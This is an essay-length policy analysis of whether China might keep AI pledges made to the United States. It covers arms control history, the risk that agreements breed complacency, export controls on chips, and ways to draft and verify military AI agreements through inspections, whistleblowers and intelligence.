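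Democracies may also seem to be reliable allies partly through luck. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies tend to develop in peaceful regions, where they are rarely called on to fight for an ally, so their promises are rarely tested.

None of this research applies easily to AI agreements. Other states can see when an ally stays out of a war, but a state can break the nuclear or Shenzhen pledge in secret. Leeds's data also end five years before the founding of the People's Republic of China.

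In *China, the United States, and Global Order* (2011), Foot and Walter compared how far the two countries had followed international norms on the use of force, exchange rates and other economic policies, nuclear non-proliferation, climate change and financial regulation. They concluded that China had moved from generally low compliance to much higher compliance on the use of force, nuclear exports and bank regulation, but that its compliance remained weak on climate and economic policy. The United States had helped to create many of the rules but followed them selectively, often because powerful domestic groups objected. These judgments come from case studies and describe China before Xi Jinping took power.

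Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter concluded that regime type explained little of this pattern. The political scientist Miles Kahler challenged them in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 18* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply. Kahler argued that China's leaders could accept a rule and then tolerate officials who ignored it, and that the secrecy of Chinese politics made real compliance hard to judge. Kahler also argued that leaving out human rights had made China's record look better. Foot and Walter agreed that the rule of law was much stronger in the United States but thought that Kahler overestimated its effect. They wrote that American regulators had failed to carry out the 2004 international agreement on bank capital and had let large firms evade existing rules, while China had applied such standards to its major banks fairly well.

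Kahler's point about secrecy is the more important one for AI. Outsiders can examine records of bank capital and carbon emissions, so studying them would not show how China behaves when nobody can check. But Foot and Walter's evidence undermines the claim that American institutions reliably make Washington keep its promises.

The evidence suggests that whether a country keeps a pledge depends more on the issue than on whether the country is a democracy or an autocracy. Xi made the hacking and Spratly promises to Obama on the same day, under the same political system. Commercial hacking stayed low for a time because Xi was already reining in the hackers and the United States was threatening sanctions. In the Spratlys, China wanted the bases for their own sake, and Obama had not threatened comparable penalties for building them.

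## Whether an agreement kept in bad faith breeds complacency

A secret Chinese breach would harm the United States more if Washington had also stopped watching for breaches. This is the lulling effect, the L in the earlier test of whether a pledge is worth making.

An agreement could make a country complacent by making a threat look smaller. If Xi promises that humans will control major attacks, Congress may spend less on defences against autonomous weapons, and intelligence chiefs may move analysts to other subjects. An agreement can also give officials who know about cheating reasons to say nothing. A president who has presented a deal as an achievement looks foolish when it fails, and an accusation may endanger other deals with the same country.

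Lulling means relaxing further than the rival's actual restraint justifies, so lower spending after an agreement isn't always a sign of it. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, counts lower costs among the main goals of arms control, along with making war less likely and less destructive. A country that saves money because its rival has disarmed has achieved one of those goals. But if the rival signed in bad faith and gave up nothing, every cut that relies on its promise is a mistake.

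### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US arms control agency, thought that governments worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what to do next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), he considered four consequences that a state might face if others caught it cheating. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might react politically. It might also take military steps, either to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or to go further.

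Restoring the balance does little to deter cheating. Suppose a state secretly builds 100 banned missiles, and its rival finds out three years later and builds 100 of its own. The cheater has had a three-year lead and is now roughly where it would have been with no agreement. To deter cheating, the rival has to go further and leave the cheater worse off.

Iklé argued in *After Detection* (1961) that a democracy may fail even to restore its military position after the other side cheats. Its leaders would have to ask voters to pay for weapons that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary, and admit that they had misjudged the other side. The cheater would offer an innocent explanation, and the evidence might be ambiguous or too secret to publish.

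Britain's behaviour in 1935 fits this argument. In March Hitler announced that Germany was rearming, which breached the Versailles Treaty. In June Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's. George H. W. Bush's silence at Malta about Soviet germ weapons also fits the argument.

Some governments do make accusations, sometimes too many. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, in which Iklé was a senior Pentagon official, repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* says that successive reports listed 7, 13 and 18 violations, and that nearly all the charges later proved inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. At least one was right, since Moscow admitted in 1989 that its radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty on missile defences. Reagan had campaigned against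 his predecessors' arms control, so he lost nothing by saying that it had failed. Iklé's problem is worse for a president who made the deal personally, as Trump did with three of the four AI pledges.

### American defence after past agreements

Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar at Harvard, examined the lulling effect in a chapter of Carnesale and Haass's *Superpower Arms Control* (1987), a book the US arms control agency commissioned. Lynn-Jones contrasted it with a "stimulating" effect, in which an agreement leads a country to arm more. The book's cases did not support the claim that agreements had lulled the United States into spending less on defence. A notice in *Foreign Affairs* summed up the evidence as "quite the contrary". The agency had an interest in the answer, although the Reagan appointees who then ran it were mostly sceptical of arms control.

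Defence budgets illustrate why such a finding needs care. The figures below are in billions of dollars, without adjustment for inflation.

| Agreement | Fiscal year of signature | Two years later | Four years later | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 54.8 | 58.1 | 81.9 | War in Vietnam |
| SALT I, 1972 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 89.6 | Withdrawal from Vietnam, high inflation |
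| SALT II, 1979 | 116.3 | 157.5 | 209.9 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's build-up |

Nominal spending rose in all three cases, and only SALT I offers much possible support for the lulling theory. Prices rose by more than a third between 1972 and 1976, so real spending fell. But it had been falling since 1968 as troops left Vietnam, and it might have fallen just as far without the agreement. Wars and inflation changed these budgets so much that they could hide a modest lulling or stimulating effect.

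American support for defence spending rose in the years just after SALT I, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Kriesberg and Klein (1980), in *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending*, report that the share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on defence rose from 12 percent in 1973 to 30 percent in 1978. The 1973 figure was probably low because of Vietnam. Many voters also knew too little about the talks to become complacent because of them. In January 1979 a CBS/*New York Times* poll indicated that a substantial majority could not say which countries were taking part. Far fewer people are likely to have heard of the Shenzhen understanding, so any complacency it causes will be among officials.

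The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea is a better candidate for an agreement that bred complacency. North Korea froze its plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, says many people believed the deal had eased or solved the problem. Meanwhile, North Korea was pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. But American intelligence kept looking and found evidence of the enrichment, and American officials confronted the North Koreans in October 2002. The United States and its partners then stopped the fuel shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the plutonium plant and tested a bomb in 2006. Washington caught the breach and responded firmly, but it still ended up facing a nuclear-armed North Korea.

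### Agreements that lead to more weapons

Arms control can increase military spending because presidents have to win votes for treaties. Kennedy promised the military a set of safeguards in return for its support of the 1963 test ban. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that his support for SALT I depended on money for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. SALT I and II also set limits loose enough to allow new weapons.

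*Ratification Premium*, a study of how presidents get arms treaties through the Senate, explains why some presidents have to concede more than others. A president with a reputation for toughness can reassure doubters easily, whereas one with a softer reputation has to offer them something. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their treaties ratified. Jimmy Carter had nearly won ratification of SALT II by offering higher defence spending when a series of crises intervened. Barack Obama won approval of New START in 2010 after promising about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons work.

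Supporters of new weapons sometimes reverse the argument and claim that spending on them gets the other side to negotiate. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* casts doubt on the strength of this link. Either way, the number of weapons may grow in the years after an agreement.

The AI pledges lack this safeguard. They did not go before a legislature, so no senator or general could demand better intelligence or stronger defences in return for support. Congress has looked for other ways to act. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Republicans agreed to put the chip bills that Democrats promoted during Xi's visit into the annual defence bill. One bill would require advanced chips to carry location tracking. Another would make allied suppliers of chipmaking equipment match American controls or face controls themselves.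 The legislators were not relaxing, but the September pledge did little to spur them, since most of the bills' support predates it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The R Street Institute argues that by the time Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system, the other members had spent years planning and shaping their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. The treaty, signed in 1922, set the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3 and stopped most new battleships for ten years. A 1930 treaty extended the halt and limited smaller warships.

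The United States neglected its navy in these years. By about 1933 it had built roughly 65 percent of the tonnage the treaties allowed, compared with about 95 percent for Japan. The treaties can't have forced this shortfall, because they set a ceiling and the United States chose to stay far below it. Complacency bred by the treaties could explain that choice, but so could reluctance to pay for ships.

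The US Army is a useful comparison with the navy because no treaty limited it. In 1920 Congress authorised about 280,000 enlisted soldiers, but for most of the next fifteen years it paid for fewer than half of them. If Congress underfunded both services, the main cause was probably common to both, such as the public's weariness after the First World War or Congress's wish to cut spending. Before the Washington conference met, many legislators already wanted to stop paying for the navy's battleship programme.

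The Depression first pushed American naval spending down, from about $374 million in fiscal 1930 to $297 million in 1934, and then up. In June 1933 Franklin Roosevelt assigned $238 million of public works money to new warships, partly to create jobs, and in March 1934 Congress authorised a fleet of the full treaty size. The American build-up therefore began while the treaty was still in force, before Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934.

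Japan withdrew openly and slowly. Its notice took effect at the end of 1936, and the United States laid down its first new battleship in October 1937, about a week before Japan laid down the *Yamato*. The *Yamato* was far larger than the old limit allowed, and Japan hid its size. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France used an escape clause in their own successor treaty to raise the size limit for battleships, so they were not bound for long by terms that Japan had rejected.

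The treaty's ban on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific is better evidence for R Street. It kept the United States from strengthening Guam and the Philippines for about fourteen years. Yet in February 1939, more than two years after the ban lapsed, the House of Representatives refused to spend $5 million on Guam's harbour, and opponents warned that the work would provoke Japan. These members knew that Japan was dangerous but feared making relations worse, and the same fear has delayed American chip controls.

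### Chip controls since the first AI pledge

The Lima pledge did not soften American chip policy. Sixteen days later, on December 2, 2024, the Biden administration widened its restrictions. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In January 2025 the administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. This is weak evidence against complacency, though, because the administration was about to leave office and the nuclear pledge had nothing to do with chips.

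The Trump administration then loosened or delayed several controls, mostly for reasons unconnected with AI pledges. In April 2025 the White House paused a planned restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to two sources cited by Michigan Public (2025). One of them said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. In May the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

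Relations with Beijing explain other delays. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report from July 2025 that the government had told its export control bureau to avoid tough moves on China, in order to protect trade talks and help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but it described something similar in early 2026. According to its story, carried by The Standard as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, the administration shelved several technology security measures before a planned summit. After the trade truce of October 2025, leaders of the office that polices foreign technology threats told staff to "focus on Iran and Russia".

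Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, attributed the restraint to China's dominance in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many electronic products. China could cut off supplies if Washington imposed new controls. A government in that position may not act even if it sees the threat clearly.

The longest documented delay in 2026 looks similar. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia's advanced chips to China. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversions in May, in August and on November 5, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. Its six sources were officials and others who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. In the last meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war. The first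 approval came in the same month as the Beijing summit, which produced the pledge to hold AI talks.

The Commerce Department denied part of this account. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a joint statement in which Commerce and the Justice Department said they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Justice had taken over the criminal case. But Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026) reports that Bessent complained publicly about the delay. Trump more or less confirmed the motive when asked about the dispute on November 16. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* quotes him as saying that acting could lead to "a blow-up with China" and that he understood "both sides of it".

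Iklé's problem therefore arose within the American government, over smuggling rather than a treaty violation. Intelligence had warned the president, and most of the senior officials present wanted to act, but the government delayed for months. The trade truce explains the delay better than the AI pledges do, since Lutnick warned of a trade war and nobody is reported to have mentioned the AI talks.

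### The week of the Shenzhen summit

The administration announced the new chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", about what 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file reports.

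The rule could matter a great deal. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres and get another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

The timing fits poorly with a strong version of the lulling theory. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, and four days later Bessent, who runs the Treasury, announced the Shenzhen pledge. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The promise about human control had evidently not persuaded him to trust China.

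The rule is weaker evidence that Washington can generally resist being lulled. It followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Both strengthened the officials and legislators who wanted tighter controls. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests the rule could help the department answer its critics. Without the defeat and the scandal, the delay might have continued through the summit.

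Beijing complained that the rule departed from the leaders' consensus but did not retaliate at once. On November 24 it extended its suspension of the mineral export ban. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the trade truce. If both governments can keep the two separate, a promise on military AI need not stop the United States from tightening chip controls.

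### Security, intelligence, weapons and safety rules

Laboratory and data centre security could slacken as well as chip controls. The most relevant case is again from early 2026, when the administration shelved restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres. David Feith, a former Trump official, warned in The Standard that such data centres could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". The November rule also formally removed a Biden-era export control on the weights of advanced AI models, but the government had announced in May 2025, a year before the Beijing summit, that it would not enforce the rule containing that control. There is no public sign that an American laboratory relaxed its security because of an AI pledge.

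Intelligence budgets are secret, so it would be hard to see if agencies moved analysts away from China, but the public evidence suggests they are still paying attention. Caputo and Curi report that a classified memo about the Megaspeed executive reached Trump in May 2026. In September, the month of Xi's state visit, three security agencies publicly accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. The instruction to "focus on Iran and Russia" followed a trade deal and went to an office in the Commerce Department, not to an intelligence agency.

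Military preparation has not visibly slowed either. Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Pentagon's memo set near-term deadlines for building the Autonomous Warfare Command. Arms sales to Taiwan are less certain. In May Trump called a pending $14 billion package a "very good negotiating chip with China", though Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that the sales were not up for negotiation, The Jerusalem Post reports. If Trump traded the package away, the United States would lose some military strength in the region, but it would do so knowingly.

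Complacency could also affect domestic safety rules if legislators decided that talks with China had dealt with the dangers of AI and that no law was needed. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in the autumn, but no public evidence suggests that they relied on the pledges. Trump cited the American lead over China as a reason to avoid new guardrails, so rivalry with China explains the opposition to the bills better than reassurance from the pledges does.

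### Neglect without an agreement

Refusing every agreement can also make a government careless. If officials treat AI mainly as a race, they see each safety measure as an advantage for the rival, and nobody is assigned to prepare for accidents that could hurt both countries. Dodge and Hochberg's advice to develop AI as fast as possible without any cooperation from China carries this risk, even if they are right that Beijing would cheat.

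During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments had faced each other with nuclear weapons for more than a decade without building a quick, secure line between their leaders. They agreed to set up a hotline the following June. The hotline did not require either side to trust the other or give up a weapon, and the R Street Institute, which opposes binding limits on AI, cites it as a model.

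Before September 2026 the United States and China had no dedicated channel for AI incidents, although American agents had already broken into outside systems that summer. Only fear of a catastrophe changed that. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting. This doesn't prove that hostility had caused the neglect, since both governments could also have been slow because the technology was new. The evidence that hostility breeds neglect is about as thin as the evidence that agreements breed complacency.

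### How large the effect could be

The 2026 delay gives a rough upper limit on the effect of the AI pledges so far. About six months passed between Trump's first approval of action in May and the new rule in November. If the pledges caused a tenth of that delay, and the trade truce and disputes inside the government caused the rest, the pledges held up the controls for less than three weeks. The one-tenth share is a guess, but a much larger share is hard to justify because the pledges appear in none of the reported arguments for delay.

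In the earlier example L was 10, compared with a benefit of 30. Nothing since 2024 suggests a higher figure for the four pledges together, and for the nuclear pledge alone L is probably close to zero. L could be higher for a broad agreement to limit AI development, because the president would have more prestige invested in it and officials would have stronger reasons to explain away a suspicious data centre. Past arms agreements do not rule out a large effect here, because few required the United States to give up much that it wanted.

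Complacency could also grow slowly, and the Shenzhen pledge is only weeks old. China's suspension of its mineral ban now runs until January 10, 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about February 17 to get a licence under the new rule. If Washington waives that requirement or stops enforcing the rule to protect its dialogue with Beijing, critics will have much better evidence of complacency than they have now.

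## Drafting and checking a pledge that may not be kept equally

American negotiators can't give China independent courts or a free press, but they can choose terms that make unequal compliance less harmful. Some terms narrow the compliance gap, others the detection gap, and others keep Washington from becoming complacent. All have drawbacks, but several don't need Beijing's consent.

### Promising what each side already wants

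The safest promise is one that each government would keep for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He doubts that the two countries can now reach binding agreements "with real teeth". Instead, each would reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and talks would supply ideas and information. The approach narrows the compliance gap by keeping v, the value of what each side gives up, close to zero.

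Parallel action doesn't depend on trust. If Chinese officials say they take a danger seriously and test for it, Sheehan doesn't think the Americans should take their word. But detailed questions often reveal whether a delegation has thought hard about a problem. By asking them, the Americans would learn more about China's competence but not much about its intentions, because a well-informed delegation could still describe safeguards that its army ignores.

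*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the Lima pledge already works this way: the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, while each had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

In an older precedent, President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces and ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The United States completed its withdrawal by July 1992, but in 2004 an American official said that Russia had not entirely kept its side. The shortfall did the United States little harm, because Bush had decided that the country no longer needed most of these weapons.

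Parallel action can't restrain a government that wants to do the opposite, and it lasts only as long as the interests behind it. If a new autonomous weapon proved decisive in a war, v could rise quickly, and either side could drop its policy without telling the other. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough.

### One text that names the armed forces

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own summary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ even on the date of the next talks. The White House promised an exchange "by November 2026", while China promised one "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have kept only the White House's promise.

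The gap is wider for the Shenzhen pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the leaders, and it doesn't mention military decisions. If Washington accused China of breaking the pledge that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described, the two governments would first dispute whether China had made it.

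Using the same words doesn't fully solve the problem. After the May summit, both governments spoke of "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, found that Washington meant competition calm enough to allow trade deals, while Beijing also meant respect for its "core interests", including Taiwan. Translation can hide a disagreement too. In the English text of the communiqué that established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises".

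A pledge that both sides can check therefore needs one published text, in both languages, with its main terms defined. The right-hand column below shows how the Shenzhen pledge might look.

| Term | What Bessent announced | A version that outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| The act | "Major military actions" | Any attack on the other country's forces or territory |
| The human role | A human "involved" | An officer who can see the target, has time to refuse, and must approve before the weapon fires |
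| The actor | "Both sides" | All armed forces, intelligence agencies and contractors, including everyone under China's Central Military Commission |

Naming the armed forces matters because other officials have handled most of the AI talks. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators mainly coordinate them. China's foreign ministry puts the AI incident channel in the seventh item of its list of the September summit's outcomes, but mentions a planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately, after the list. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that the AI channel doesn't cover an accident in a missile unit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) calls the Chinese statement "light on details". Neither government has said whether the military memorandum will cover AI.

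Precise wording narrows the compliance gap, because the two armies can no longer follow different rules and both truthfully claim to comply. It also makes evidence more useful, since an intercepted order can more easily contradict a clear rule than a vague one.

Defining precisely what counts as an attack makes the negotiation harder, because each side has to reveal which uses of AI it most wants to keep. Officials may narrow the definition until it covers nothing that either army wanted to do. With a precise rule, a reluctant government can also see exactly what it can get away with. But if Trump and Xi want a common text, they have an early chance to publish one in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

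### Expiry, review and exit

An expiry date limits how long the United States can keep a pledge that China is secretly breaking. Suppose the United States loses 10 units of value each year it keeps the pledge, China cheats from the start, and the United States has a 20 percent chance of finding out each year. With no expiry date, the United States on average takes five years to discover the cheating and loses 50 units. If the pledge lapses after two years unless both sides renew it, the average loss without renewal is 18 units.

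That saving depends on what happens at renewal. If officials extend the pledge automatically, the loss rises back towards 50. To keep the saving, Washington would have to ask for some evidence of Chinese compliance before renewing, and let the pledge lapse if there was none.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea shows how such terms can work. It was meant to stop the two countries' warships and aircraft from harassing each other. It renewed automatically every three years, but either side could leave with six months' notice. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting through the tensions of the early 1980s. A yearly review gives each side a routine chance to ask about suspicious behaviour before making a public accusation.

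An exit clause should require notice and free both sides on the same day. Its main use is to reassure a partner that fears open withdrawal or quiet neglect, as China does with American presidents, because a government that stopped complying without notice would clearly be violating the agreement. The clause would do little to stop secret cheating, since a government that cheats in secret wouldn't give notice.

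The notice period for withdrawal should match the time the other side needs to recover. The 1963 test ban requires three months and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six. Thirty days might be enough for a rule on who approves an attack, since an army can change its procedures quickly. A pledge that led one side to cancel a weapon would need a much longer notice period.

A pledge is less credible if it is easy to leave, and each renewal gives both sides a chance to demand something else. Wu reports that Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by only two months in September. If an AI pledge expired at the same time as a tariff deal, either government could threaten to let it lapse to win a concession on soybeans or chips. A term of two or three years, ending well away from the trade deadlines, would make that less tempting.

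### Why equal inspection rights leave unequal knowledge

Reciprocal inspections can still leave the two sides unequally informed, because they add to what each side already knows, and China starts out knowing far more about the United States than the United States knows about China. In the earlier example, the United States had a 20 percent chance of discovering a Chinese breach, and China had a 70 percent chance of discovering an American one. Suppose each inspection has a 30 percent chance of finding a breach that other methods have missed.

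| Inspections allowed to each side | Chance that the US discovers a Chinese breach | Chance that China discovers an American breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 70% |
| One | 44% | 79% |
| Two | 61% | 85% |

Equal inspection rights narrow the gap but don't close it. The real gap would probably be wider, because Chinese inspectors in the United States could check what they saw against budget documents, congressional reports and former employees' accounts, while American inspectors in China would have little to check against what their hosts showed them.

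China is unlikely to grant the United States extra inspections to make up the difference. It could more easily publish its own military rule on human control, as the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. A published rule would give inspectors and defectors a standard to judge conduct against, though it wouldn't prove compliance.

Inspections can also reveal information that would help the other side win a war, which may explain why arms control is uncommon. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it creates this danger, and that often no level of monitoring does both. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for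 almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

In the earlier example, China complied only if its chance of being caught was at least 50 percent, which takes two inspections. Now suppose China gains 40 from a pledge that both sides keep, and each inspection exposes military secrets worth 25. China would accept one inspection, because it would lose 25 to gain 40, but not two, because it would lose 50. China would therefore sign only an agreement that it would then break. If less revealing inspections each exposed secrets worth only 15, China would lose 30 from two inspections and could sign an agreement that it would keep.

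Iraq had reason to fear inspectors. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspection team's access to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States is also wary of inspectors. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But the American law implementing the treaty allows the president to refuse if an inspection might threaten national security.

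Human control of weapons closely fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. To prove that officers approve every attack, an army would have to show how its commanders receive targets and how long they take to decide. An enemy who learned that each approval took 40 seconds would know how many missiles to fire at once to overwhelm them.

The two armies could reveal less by exchanging sealed records. Each weapon would log the officer's approval, and a computer would turn the log into a short code, called a hash, that reveals nothing about the contents. Each army would send the code to the other side at once and keep the log secret. After a disputed attack, it could open the log, and the other side could check it against the code to confirm that nobody had altered it since. But a dishonest army could record false approvals from the start or never log some attacks, and the log wouldn't show whether the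 officer had really thought about the target. No army is known to have agreed to anything like this.

Negotiators can also narrow a pledge until it can be checked without inspectors. In early 1963 Washington wanted about seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, because distant instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow offered two or three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned tests only in the air, in space and underwater, where each could detect the other's tests from outside its territory.

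### What Washington can check without Beijing

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, or "layers", for verifying rules on large AI systems. Three monitor computer chips and three depend on people. National intelligence is the only one they list as possibly feasible for a country acting alone.

The table also includes some tools from *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying a ban on advanced AI research.

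| Tool | Must China cooperate? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Yes | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Yes | Both sides would have to vet and install them |
| Sensors that measure a data centre's power use | Yes | Needs secure computers that both sides trust |
| Formal interviews with staff | Yes | People may lie well |
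| Short-notice inspections | Yes | No country has ever used this right under the chemical weapons treaty |
| Secure channels and asylum for whistleblowers | No, but China would obstruct them | Few people may come forward, and some may invent stories |
| Spying, intercepts and satellites | No | Uncertain results that are hard to show to others |
| Published research and downloadable models | No | Reveals little about military use |

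The chip-based tools would do little to check the four existing pledges, because Baker and colleagues designed them to monitor thousands of chips running for months. Even AI research can use too little computing power to be detected. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models took less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, and judges equipment on that scale "effectively undetectable".

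Whistleblowers are therefore more promising for a military pledge, and Washington could do more to attract them. Scher suggests secure and anonymous channels, strong incentives, and guaranteed asylum for whistleblowers and their families, since the state could otherwise punish relatives who stayed behind. Scher's model for rewards is the US financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

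The CIA already encourages Chinese officials to contact it securely, and in May 2025 it published two videos in Mandarin for that purpose. Washington could add AI pledges to the subjects it wants to hear about, without asking Beijing or announcing the change.

A modest increase in insiders' willingness to speak could make a secret much more likely to come out. In the earlier calculation, each Chinese insider had a 0.1 percent chance of speaking, so a secret shared by 200 people had an 18 percent chance of coming out. If asylum raised each insider's chance to 0.5 percent, the chance of the secret coming out would rise to 63 percent. For a secret that only 20 people knew, it would still be below 10 percent.

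Asylum also gives people a reason to lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq had mobile germ weapons laboratories. The United States used the story to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted he had made it up. An informant's account of a Chinese drone unit would need support from intercepts or documents before anyone acted on it. A public offer of asylum to Chinese military engineers would also anger Beijing, which treats such disclosures as espionage.

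Intelligence agencies can monitor another country better if it agrees not to interfere. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each country to use its national technical means and forbade interference with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the same principle in a far more ambitious proposal, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, with joint controls on chips. The agreement would also protect each country's own efforts to check the other, because neither would rely on a shared inspectorate alone. The narrow pledges could include that protection without the rest of the scheme.

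### Staying prepared for a breach

When the Senate debated the 1963 test ban, the Joint Chiefs of Staff would support it only with four safeguards, which Kennedy promised to Senate leaders in writing. All four were steps the United States could take at home, without Soviet cooperation, to guard against its own complacency and a sudden Soviet breach. Each has a rough equivalent for a pledge on human control of weapons.

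| The 1963 safeguard | An equivalent for military AI |
|---|---|
| Keep testing underground, which the treaty allowed | Keep developing autonomous weapons that people supervise |
| Maintain modern laboratories that attract good scientists | Keep engineers who understand fully autonomous weapons and how to defeat them |
| Stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere | Prepare faster approval rules for use if the pledge ends |
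| Improve the means of detecting foreign tests | Pay for analysts and sensors that follow the Chinese military's use of AI |

The United States carried out much of this programme. It launched the first Vela satellites, which could detect nuclear explosions in space, a week after the treaty took effect. It kept a site on Johnston Island in the Pacific ready for atmospheric tests until Congress stopped funding it in 1993, but never resumed such tests.

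The safeguards had drawbacks besides their expense. The United States went on to conduct several hundred underground tests, so the treaty made the air cleaner but did little to slow weapons development. Readiness can also look like preparation to cheat. This problem is worse for software, because Chinese intelligence could see that a Pacific test site was idle but could not easily tell whether an American fast-approval mode was switched off.

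To help keep officials alert, Congress could require the State Department's yearly public arms control report to include an entry for each AI pledge, with one of three findings: China appears to be keeping it, China appears to be breaking it, or the United States can't tell. The third finding would probably be the most common for military AI. Publishing that finding every year would remind legislators that a promise isn't evidence of compliance, and the officials who sign the report would have to ask what the intelligence agencies had looked for.

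Reports can expose sources, though a classified annex would protect them. A president may also press the department to distort a report, either to protect a summit or to justify leaving a deal. That is harder to guard against, but a separate assessment sent directly to Congress by the intelligence agencies would make a distorted report easier to challenge.

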